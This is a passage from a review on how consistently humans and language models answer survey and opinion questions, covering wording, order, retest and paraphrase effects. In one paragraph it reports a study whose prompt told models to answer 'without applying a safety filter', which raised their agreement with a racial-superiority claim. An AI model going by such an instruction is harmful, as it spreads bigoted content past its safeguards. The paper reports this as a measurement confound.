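Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people, who endorse neither, and support this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, argues instead that people bring the same attitude to both questions but translate it differently into yes and no. On her account, both questions are equally valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern when it answered no to both "approve" and "oppose",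 and either explanation could apply.

*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the asymmetry in Rugg's question reappeared in 36 repetitions across ten countries and seven languages, but it doesn't appear for every topic. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, found that 19 percent would forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32 percent would not allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were nearly equal, at 34 and 35 percent.

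Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and ran many others, which they collected in a 1981 book. The results below come from that work, as reported by Silber and colleagues and by Kalton and Schuman in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982).

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow a speech against religion, or allow "the freedom" to make it | 65.8 percent in favour without "the freedom", 71.7 percent with it |
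| Blame individuals more than social conditions for crime, or the reverse | 59.6 percent agreed with the first statement, 43.2 percent disagreed with the second |
| What people most want in a job, chosen from a list or in their own words | 59.1 percent chose a sense of accomplishment from the list, 21.3 percent gave a comparable answer unprompted |
| Opinion on two obscure bills, without or with a "no opinion" option | About 30 percent gave an opinion without the option, 10 percent or fewer with it |

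The crime statements are exact opposites, so the two percentages would match if the form of the question had no effect. The 16-point difference suggests acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. On the job question, nearly 60 percent of the answers people gave in their own words fitted none of the five listed options, so the list itself limited what people could say.

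A wording effect can also reveal something about the respondents. Silber and colleagues repeated the "freedom" experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The word raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. They conclude that the word has this effect where people value freedom. Part of their evidence for what each country values is the text of its national anthem, which is a rather loose measure.

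Experienced analysts therefore distrust single percentages and compare groups instead, assuming that a change in wording shifts everyone's answers about equally. Schuman and Presser called this assumption "form-resistant correlation". It often holds, but Kalton and Schuman give exceptions. In one, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from a list of job values, but this difference disappeared when the question was open-ended.

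### Question order

Earlier questions in an interview can affect answers as much as the wording does. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters. The figure was 73 percent among people who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Most people want access for their own reporters, and after saying so they feel obliged to allow the same for the other side.

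Later repetitions, which often used North Korea as the communist country, found a weaker pattern. Silber and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in only 36 percent of the samples, although the effect was clear when they pooled all the samples.

Other order effects occur when a specific question comes before a general one. In a British experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 34 percent of people said driving standards had fallen, but only 27 percent did if they had just answered a question about young drivers. Perhaps those people took the general question to mean all the other drivers. Schuman and his colleagues found a similar effect with two questions about abortion, and Stark, Silber and colleagues (2020) tested it in twelve countries in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. The effect appeared even in some countries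 where this explanation predicted none, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Education made no difference to the strength of the order effects in their study, which suggests that such effects are not confined to people who know little about politics.

Answers about facts can change too. In a US crime survey, people who first answered questions about police and neighbourhood safety reported about 20 percent more personal crimes against them than people who did not. The earlier questions may have jogged their memories or made them keener to have something to report.

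### Asking the same people again

To see whether individuals change their answers, researchers interview the same people more than once, in what is called a panel. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give typical results from January and June 1980. Americans placed themselves on a seven-point scale from believing the country should try hard to get along with Russia to believing this would be a big mistake. Even with the answers grouped into four categories (either side, the middle and "unsure"), only half gave the same answer both times. About 30 percent would have done so by chance, so Cohen's kappa is just under 0.3.

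Only about 13 percent of people switched from one side to the other. The others who changed their answers moved to or from a middle or "unsure" answer.

### Three explanations

Philip Converse started the debate over what changing answers mean in 1964, using a panel survey from 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews his argument. Answers to policy questions two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5, yet the overall percentages hardly moved. The correlations over four years were about as high as those over two. If people had been changing their minds, the correlations should have been lower over the longer gap.

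Converse concluded that many people had no attitude at all and chose an answer almost at random, out of politeness or to hide their ignorance. His "black-and-white" model divides the public into people whose attitude never changes and people who in effect toss a coin. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse allowed for some real change in attitudes on those.

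Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same panel and argued that people have stable attitudes, but vague questions and answer categories make those attitudes hard to report accurately. Once he estimated this error and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

Zaller and Feldman reject the assumption that a person normally has one attitude on an issue. They use "considerations" to mean reasons for favouring one side, and argue that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people average the considerations in mind at that moment, and recent thoughts are more likely to be among them. A person who rarely thinks about an issue may answer from a single consideration.

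### What each explanation predicts

The three accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, and 70 percent of people give the same answer when interviewers ask it again. Converse's model can produce this if 40 percent of people have a fixed attitude and 60 percent toss a coin, because half of the coin-tossers repeat themselves by luck:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70

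Vague questions can produce it too. If everyone has a fixed attitude but an answer matches it only 81.6 percent of the time, the share who repeat their answer is

0.816² + 0.184² = 0.70

The result is the same if each person holds mixed considerations, 81.6 percent of them favoring one side, and bases each answer on one picked at random.

A third interview doesn't help distinguish the three cases. The share of people who give the same answer all three times is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55 in the first case and 0.816³ + 0.184³ = 0.55 in the others. In all three cases, people who switched between the first two interviews are equally likely to give either answer in the third. Converse's panel had only three interviews, which helps explain why other researchers could interpret the same data so differently.

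Interviewing each person ten times would distinguish Converse's account from the other two. If Converse is right, 40 percent of people would never change their answer and the rest would say yes about half the time. Under either of the other accounts, only 13 percent would never change, and a typical person would take the same side about eight times in ten.

Repeating a question cannot show whether people's answers change because the question is vague or because they hold mixed considerations, since both explanations predict the same pattern of answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something about the interview.

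| Explanation | Ten interviews | A clearer question | An earlier question that brings one side to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | Some people never change, the rest answer at random | Little effect | No effect on people who choose blindly |
| Vague question | Answers scatter around each person's fixed position | Steadier answers | May change how people read the question |
| Mixed considerations | Answers scatter around each person's usual leaning | Conflict remains | Moves answers towards that side, mainly among people who are torn |

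### The evidence for and against

People offer opinions on things they know nothing about. In a Cincinnati survey that Smith cites, 33 percent took a side on a law that did not exist. But such answers are often not random. Many people who supported the obscure Monetary Control Act seem to have guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, when it dealt with bank regulation. Someone who guesses this way will probably guess the same way next time, so a steady answer doesn't prove they had an opinion before being asked.

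A stricter test is whether people who switch sides also answer other questions at random. Smith compared answers on power and housing with answers on four other domestic issues, using gamma, a measure of association for ordered categories. Gamma averaged 0.41 to 0.45 among people who had kept their position and 0.09 to 0.13 among those who had switched, which is close to what Converse predicted. Robert Erikson ran the test on all eight issues in the panel and found 0.60 for those who had kept their position and 0.29 for switchers. The switchers' answers on most issues therefore contained some information, and Erikson rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model.

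Converse's account also implies that uninformed and uninterested people should change their answers more. Achen, Erikson and Smith all found no relationship in Converse's own panel between changing answers and education or political interest. Results from other panels were mixed. Later studies that tested political knowledge directly found that better-informed people gave more stable answers, and Schuman and Presser found the same of people who considered the particular issue important. General interest in politics may be a poor guide to whether someone has thought about a specific issue such as power and housing.

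These early null results, and the finding that correlations did not fall with time, favour the view that the questions are at fault. The weakness of this view is that "measurement error" is mostly a name for whatever the attitude does not explain. Zaller and Feldman point out that this error typically makes up half or more of the variance, and that nobody had explained what produced it. Some single questions, such as which party a person identifies with, are also as stable as scales built from 25 questions, which would be surprising if error in single questions were the whole problem.

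Zaller and Feldman tried to observe the considerations directly. Interviewers asked the same Americans in May and again in June 1987 about job guarantees, government services and aid to black people, and had them say what came to mind. In May, one teacher wanted more spending on services because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

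Among people who explained their answers after giving them, those whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side gave the same answer 87 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the question. Those whose remarks were evenly divided gave the same answer 50 to 59 percent of the time, but only seven to eleven people per question were in this group. Conflicting remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would change. The teacher sounded certain in both interviews, as would many others who later changed their answer.

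An obvious weakness of this evidence is that people who explain an answer they have just given may be defending it, in which case the answer produced the remarks. The remarks and answers correlated at about 0.70 when people gave their remarks after answering, and at about 0.40 when they gave them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to coding errors, and they accept that the correlations alone do not establish causation.

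Order effects are better evidence because the researcher controls the order of the questions. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. Other people did not shift at all. Neither blind guessing nor a vague question would obviously produce that pattern.

One of the theory's predictions failed. If unstable answers come from hasty, incomplete searches of memory, people who discuss an issue before answering should give more stable answers. Among less-informed people, those who discussed the issues first gave less stable answers. On job guarantees, the correlation between their two interviews was 0.45, compared with 0.68 for those given the ordinary version. The comparison was flawed because only the ordinary version offered a "no interest" option, which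 removed many less-informed people from that group. Still, Tim Wilson and colleagues had found in separate experiments that giving reasons can make people's stated attitudes less predictive.

The explanations based on vague questions and mixed considerations also overlap. "Government services" can mean schools or bureaucracy, so the teacher's reversal could count as a new reading of a vague question or as a new consideration. The evidence best supports a mixture of explanations. Some people have no view on obscure issues and guess. Most people lean one way on familiar issues, but their answers still vary, and a better question would remove only some of that variation.

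### Separating the attitude from the method

A person's answers to two questions may agree because the attitudes are related or because the questions have the same format. Someone inclined to agree with any statement will give matching answers to unrelated statements. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to separate these two causes. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate highly, and more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.

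Willem Saris and Frank Andrews later turned this into a model of the single survey answer. With every variable rescaled to a variance of 1,

answer = *r* × true score + error

true score = *v* × attitude + *m* × method effect

The method effect is a person's usual reaction to a question format, such as a habit of agreeing. It is part of the true score here because it recurs whenever the person answers in that format. The reliability of the answer is *r*². The share of the variance in the true score that comes from the attitude is *v*², which Saris and Andrews call validity, and the rest, *m*² = 1 − *v*², comes from the method effect. The quality of the question is the product *r*²*v*², the share of the variance in answers that the attitude explains.

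Suppose *r*² and *v*² are both 0.81, and a person's attitudes to taxation and immigration correlate at 0.30 across the public.

| Comparison | Formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same attitude, same method, asked again | *r*² | 0.81 |
| Same attitude, different methods | *r*²*v*² | 0.66 |
| Different attitudes, same method | *r*²(0.30*v*² + *m*²) | 0.35 |
| Different attitudes, different methods | 0.30*r*²*v*² | 0.20 |

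Measuring the two attitudes in the same format raises the correlation between them from 0.20 to 0.35. Even if the attitudes were unrelated, answers in the same format would correlate at 0.15. A retest in one format cannot detect this added correlation.

Researchers usually need at least three attitudes and three methods to estimate the model. The methods also have to differ substantially, because two similar questionnaires share most of their method effects. The European Social Survey has used this approach widely, and researchers have now used it to estimate the quality of thousands of survey questions. The main practical difficulty is that each person has to answer questions on the same subject several times and may remember their earlier answers.

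### How steady people are

Retest figures for people depend on what they answered and how long the researchers waited.

| What people answered | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three policy questions, 1987 | One month | Correlations of 0.38 to 0.86 |
| Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire | Eight weeks | Correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Two policy questions, 1980 | Six months | About half gave the same answer |
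| Policy questions in Converse's panel | Two years | Correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 |
| A question about risk, US households | Two years | 41 percent changed their answer |

The one-month range is wide partly because each correlation comes from only 29 to 62 people. Personality scores are steadier than single questions partly because they combine many answers.

These figures can reflect both measurement error and real changes in opinion. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, note that researchers repeat questions for two purposes, to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. Two interviews are not enough to separate error from change. If true scores at the two times correlate at *s*, the correlation between the answers is reliability × *s*, so a correlation of 0.4 could mean that the question is poor or that people changed their minds.

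Three interviews can separate them under some assumptions. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that if reliability stays constant and each change is unrelated to the one before,

reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.4, roughly as in Converse's panel, reliability is 0.4 and nobody's true score has moved relative to anyone else's. If the correlation over the longest gap were 0.32, reliability would be 0.5, and true scores would correlate at 0.8 from one interview to the next.

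This table therefore has no direct counterpart to two runs of a model minutes apart. The 41 percent of households that changed their answer were asked again after two years, and some may have had good reason to answer differently. Asking them again after ten minutes would still not be equivalent, because people remember their answers. The retest correlations also compare people, while reruns of one model compare questions.

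Retesting a person after even one month changes more than rerunning a prompt on a model does. By June, the teacher had heard other news, had other conversations, and had different things in mind than in May. Running an identical prompt in a fresh session keeps the context the same. A closer match to the human retest would also vary the text before the question.

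## Asking the identical question again

When a model gets exactly the same prompt in a new session, any difference between its answers must come from the random choice of tokens, rounding in the hardware, the reasoning the model writes before answering, or a change its developer has made to the model.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Sampling is the most obvious reason a model answers the same question differently, and its effect depends on the temperature. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, two runs agree 52 percent of the time at that temperature but 79 percent of the time at temperature 0.2. The model's underlying preference for "yes" is the same in both cases, so a retest agreement rate means little unless the temperature is also reported.

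The output sometimes changes when the same question is repeated, even at temperature 0, where there is no random choice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit, and a language model performs a vast number of additions for every token. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6.

Rounding makes results differ between runs because the numbers aren't always added in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the changes in order to the way a provider's servers process many users' prompts together in a batch. When the size of the batch changes, the software may add the numbers in a different order. The answer to a question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

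These tiny rounding differences change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

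Rounding will rarely change a one-word answer, because the top candidates are rarely close enough to a tie, but a long reply contains many tokens that could change. If rounding changed one token in a thousand (an invented figure), a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one change. After the first change, the model would be continuing a different text. Engineers can prevent this with software that gives the same result regardless of the batch, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical output across repeated runs. Researchers who run an open model themselves can use such software, but customers of a company's service depend on what the company has installed.

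Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the program samples that text too. The probability of the final answer can therefore hide how much a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning about assisted dying end in favour and half against, and the model then states the conclusion it reached with a probability of 0.99. Someone who looked only at that probability would think the model was almost certain, but two complete runs would disagree half the time.

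The amount of reasoning also affects a model's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared six models' questionnaire scores at minimal and high reasoning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed three to four times as much as they would between identical runs. The other four models' scores changed at most about twice as much as they would between identical runs.

Finally, the company may have changed the model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" that helps customers track such changes. Lin lists unannounced updates by providers among the reasons studies can't be replicated, but doesn't estimate how much they change answers.

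A researcher can check whether a model's answers have changed over time by running a fixed set of prompts many times on each of two dates. If a model says yes in 70 of 100 runs in March and 55 of 100 in June, the drop of 15 points is 2.2 times its standard error of 6.8 points, so sampling alone is an unlikely explanation. With only one run on each date, the researcher could not tell a model update from random variation. A retest is sometimes no longer possible. *Plausible but Not Valid* could not query four of its models again for a later part of the study, because the service had retired them or kept limiting requests.

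### Retest figures for simulated respondents

Several recent studies report retest figures for models that play survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit, is the broadest. It compares 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. Each model received the profile of a real employee, with details such as age, job and sector, and answered as that person.

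For the retest, the researchers gave each model the same 30 profiles 20 times and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the questionnaire scores. The median ICC among the 31 models with repeated runs was 0.87. DeepSeek 3.2 had the lowest, 0.52, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models with the highest, 0.93. The human reference, pooled from published retest studies, was 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it.

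This comparison favours the models, since people retake a questionnaire only after an interval.

The audit also scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its simulated answers resembled the human data. The score covers the spread of the answers, the correlations between questions, and the differences between groups of employees, among other things. The real answers of the 100 employees the models simulated scored 0.89, and the best model scored 0.81. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last with 0.59.

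Both models greatly exaggerated the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement. This effect was 0.16 among the real employees, but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the data from these two models and three others. A simple classifier could also tell every model's answers from the employees' with few mistakes. The researchers therefore concluded that simulated respondents cannot replace a human sample, however plausible their individual answers look.

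Reliability was a poor predictor of human-likeness. Claude Opus 4.7 had an ICC of 0.91 and ranked fourth for human-likeness, while Qwen 3.5 ranked sixth with an ICC of only 0.60.

The audit covers models available by mid-June 2026. It gives little basis for guessing how reliable later models are, so each new model needs its own retest. GPT-5.5 was less reliable than GPT-5.4, with an ICC of 0.87 compared with 0.93, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ICC of 0.93 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.73.

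*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, from November 2026, used only two questions, both about vaccines. Three models, run at a temperature of 0.2, predicted the answers of 340 real Americans. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.60 on whether vaccines are safe and 0.77 on confidence in federal oversight of their safety. Alpha for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions.

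The low temperature probably raised all of these figures. GPT-5.4-mini probably also scored low because it gave nearly everyone similar answers. It predicted that all 340 people would agree or strongly agree that vaccines are safe, and its predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. That left little difference between respondents for the runs to reproduce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more consistent but often wrong. It predicted that 34 percent of these people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did.

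### How much of the reliability comes from the persona

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, show where the differences between simulated respondents come from. They built each persona from a real participant in the European Social Survey, using 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their ratings of 21 personal values. GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, at its fixed temperature of 1.

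The average ICC was 0.83, and 70.5 percent of the pairs of answers were identical. But the results varied widely between questions, as these four examples show. The variances are relative to the variance of real people's answers to the same question.

| Question | Run-to-run variance | Total variance | ICC | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility to reduce climate change | 0.038 | 0.716 | 0.95 | 62% |
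| Government should reduce income differences | 0.076 | 0.528 | 0.86 | 90% |
| The country needs loyalty towards its leaders | 0.263 | 1.204 | 0.78 | 74% |
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.65 | 92% |

Interest in politics had the lowest ICC of all 15 questions but the highest share of identical answers. GPT-5-mini described 89 percent of the personas as "quite interested", so the answers varied very little, and a few changes between runs accounted for a large part of that variation. The question about loyalty had nearly six times as much run-to-run variance, but its ICC was higher because answers differed much more from one persona to another. The climate question used a scale from 0 to 10, which allows many small changes that barely affect the ICC.

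Most of the variation between personas comes from the text of the prompt. Using the 31 attributes, Suchecki and Florès could predict 73 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 19 percent of the variance in the real people's answers. On responsibility for climate change, a single line about how much the person cares for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variance in the model's answers.

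A prompt describing someone who cares very much about nature produces a high number on nearly every run, and a prompt describing the opposite produces a low one. This difference counts as true score in the ICC. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, and about half of the variation that the persona explained disappeared.

These coefficients can't be applied to a model's own views. On the climate question, differences between personas accounted for 0.678 of the total variance of 0.716. If someone asked GPT-5-mini the question without a persona, only variation between runs would remain.

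### Repeated questions to consumer chatbots

The studies described so far sent prompts by program, with settings the researchers knew. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people put the same 62 questions to ten consumer systems between December 2025 and February 2026. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. Each person pasted every question into a new chat on the system's ordinary website, with its default settings.

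"Drift" in the title means how far an answer departs from a reference answer written by experts, as rated by the participants, rather than change over time. The evidence on repeatability comes from a separate automated score, from 0 to 1, for how similar one system's texts were to each other. Scores ranged from 0.72 for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 scored 0.79 in ChatGPT and 0.76 in GitHub Copilot.

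These figures are hard to compare with an ICC because replies can reach the same conclusion in very different words, or opposite conclusions in nearly identical ones. The participants also asked their questions over three months and from several continents, so the scores may reflect updates and differences between accounts as well as sampling. Perplexity, one of the ten systems, searches the web before it answers, and its search results can change. The scores reflect the variation users see, but they can't separate these causes.

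It does provide another case of consistent answers that people rated poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the higher similarity scores, 0.83. But on a scale from 0 percent for a perfect match with the experts to 100 percent for the worst possible rating, its answers averaged 80.5 percent, compared with 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was only slightly more consistent. Comparing replies with a single reference answer can lower the ratings of good replies that take a different approach, so the gap may partly reflect style.

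### From one prompt to another

High retest agreement shows that a model's answer to one exact prompt is reproducible with the same settings and model version. This helps an auditor check someone else's result, but it is not evidence of how the model would answer if the prompt were worded differently.

*Plausible but Not Valid* found that a model's average answer to a question moved by about 0.05 points between two runs of the same questionnaire. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, with the same profiles, moved it by 0.26 points, about five times as much. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.29 points with the change of language, despite its ICC of 0.93.

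Rearranging a prompt can change a model's answers even when the information stays the same. In the vaccine study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost perfectly repeatable answers about federal oversight, with an alpha of 0.98. But moving party identification to the top of each person's profile raised the agreement between its predictions and the real answers by 0.12, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa.

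## Rewording the question: political opinions

To test rewording, someone has to write and check a second version of each question. Political opinions show how much the results depend on this work, because researchers have given models the same few questionnaires in many different wordings.

### How researchers write paraphrases

A political prompt usually contains an instruction (such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition?"), a statement, and a list of possible answers. Researchers can reword any of these. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* changed only the instruction. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, changed the statements too. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real parliamentary motions, so they kept the motions' wording and changed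 the instruction and the answer labels.

A language model often writes the paraphrases. Ceron and colleagues had ChatGPT produce three versions of each of 239 statements. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had GPT-4o-mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. This takes little work, but one model's paraphrases may resemble each other, and similar wordings share errors that inflate measured reliability.

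*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* used a translation program to turn each statement into German and back. This leaves researchers little room to pick wordings that suit them. But nine of the 62 English statements came back unchanged, which can only raise the agreement between versions.

Other researchers make controlled edits to tell which change affected the answer. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues used four kinds of edit: substituting a synonym, substituting an antonym, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, and adding a stronger phrase of that kind. For "Is nuclear power safe?", the antonym version is "Is nuclear power dangerous?", and an agreement-seeking version might be "Nuclear power is safe, isn't it?" In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large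 Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) applied eleven kinds of change to questions from the World Values Survey and found that even the largest models they tested were sensitive to phrasing.

The checks on these paraphrases vary a lot. Ceron and colleagues had native speakers read a sample of 60. One author of the Alhetelah and Ahmad study read all 1,000 and corrected about 7 percent, but we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* had the most thorough check. Its authors read every English paraphrase and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. For the other languages, they asked 546 people whether all the versions of a question meant the same thing. The raters judged the versions equivalent more often than chance would predict, but that is weak evidence of equivalence.

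### When a paraphrase asks a different question

Alhetelah and Ahmad print one set of paraphrases in full. The original asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", and another asks whether students should have the right to attend without paying fees. Someone could favour free tuition because it helps the economy but deny that anyone has a right to it, or think it fair but unaffordable. Abolishing fees also wouldn't remove other financial burdens, such as rent. A careful respondent might therefore say yes to some of these questions and no to others, so part of the inconsistency that the study reports may come from differences in meaning between its questions.

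In one of the pairs that the more thorough check caught, the difference is subtler. One version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility. People can support a policy without thinking the government has a duty to adopt it.

In both cases, if an informed person with a settled view could sensibly answer the two versions differently, a model that does so is not necessarily inconsistent. This test is stricter than checking whether the two sentences look alike.

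The same test applies to instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models discussed each statement before choosing an answer, this instruction raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. That is a large effect, but the models were told to go along with the statement, so the result is a poor guide to how they respond to a paraphrase.

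### Negated and opposite statements

A model that agrees with everything will pass any paraphrase test. Researchers therefore also reverse the meaning of a statement and check whether the model's answer reverses too.

Ceron and colleagues had native speakers reverse each statement in two ways. The speakers negated it by adding a word such as "not", and they also wrote an opposite without a negation, changing the main verb or adjective if they could. For example, the negation of "The government should raise the fuel tax" would be "The government should not raise the fuel tax", and the opposite would be "The government should lower the fuel tax". The negation is the stricter test, because someone who wants the tax left as it is can consistently reject both raising and lowering it.

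The statements came from voting advice websites in seven European countries. People use these websites to compare their opinions with those of political parties. Six models answered English translations of the statements, 30 times for each prompt. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements in the original, paraphrased, negated and opposite versions. The table gives Cohen's kappa between answers to the original statements and answers to each reworded version. A consistent respondent should have a kappa near 1 for paraphrases and a strongly negative one for negations.

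| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students across paraphrases but much less consistent across negations, so testing only paraphrases would have missed the difference. If respondents agreed with half the statements in each version, the model's kappa of −0.36 would mean that it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 32 percent of the time, compared with about 16 percent for the students' kappa of −0.69.

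A low score on negations has at least two possible causes. The model may tend to agree with whatever it reads, or it may handle the word "not" badly. The students' scores also fell well short of −1, which suggests that negated policy statements are hard for people too, though six students are a small comparison group.

Rewording the instruction instead of the statement changed how the models ranked for consistency. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six instructions for 83 percent of the statements, compared with 75 percent for Llama 2 70B and 36 percent for Llama 2 7B. When the statement was reworded, GPT-3.5 was less consistent than Llama 2 70B. A model's robustness to rewording therefore depends on which part of the prompt changes.

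Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. On these statements, the models agreed with left-leaning parties most often. The larger models favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but most of them also favoured law-and-order policies. The models generally had no clear position on migration. The tests compared answers within one instruction at a time, so the remaining answers could still have varied between instructions. They varied less between instructions than the unfiltered answers did for every model except GPT-3.5, which is some evidence that the filter removed noise.

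### How far the Political Compass moves

Much of the research on models' politics uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

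By early 2024, at least twelve published studies had given this test to models. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that only three of them had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. The paper therefore tried ten versions of the instruction on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B at temperature 0, with a prompt that pressed the models to pick an option.

GPT-3.5's answers placed it at (−1.5, −1.9) when it was asked how it "perceives" the statements, and at (−3.2, −4.4) when it was asked to "state" its opinion. The two points are about three units apart, farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. Mistral's positions under different wordings were also up to about three units apart. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording.

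A few changed answers can produce a three-unit shift, so a shift of that size need not mean a change of ideology. Debevc and colleagues worked out the scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. At those rates, reversing the answers to two economic statements and six social ones would move GPT-3.5 as far as it went.

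The result also comes from the two most distant of ten versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. A model could read "perceive" as a request to interpret a statement rather than judge it.

The answers to individual statements are more informative than the map. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the instruction used the word "thoughts", but disagreed when it used "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. These counts include any statement on which at least one of the ten versions produced agreement and another produced disagreement, which is a demanding standard of consistency. If each version independently had a 5 percent chance of departing from the model's usual answer, any two versions would disagree less than 10 percent of the time, but about 40 percent of statements would show a contradiction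 among the ten, close to GPT-3.5's 37 percent.

### Five hundred versions of each statement

Ten wordings may also be too few to find the ones that change an answer. If 2 percent of reasonable paraphrases of a statement reverse a model's answer, a researcher who tries ten has an 82 percent chance of finding none of them.

In the 2024 conference paper *Yes, no, maybe?*, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger tested 500 paraphrases of every statement in the Political Compass Test. Even models with high overall stability reversed their answers for some paraphrases. Stability also differed considerably between statements within the same model, so a good average score doesn't show that a model's answer to any particular statement is stable.

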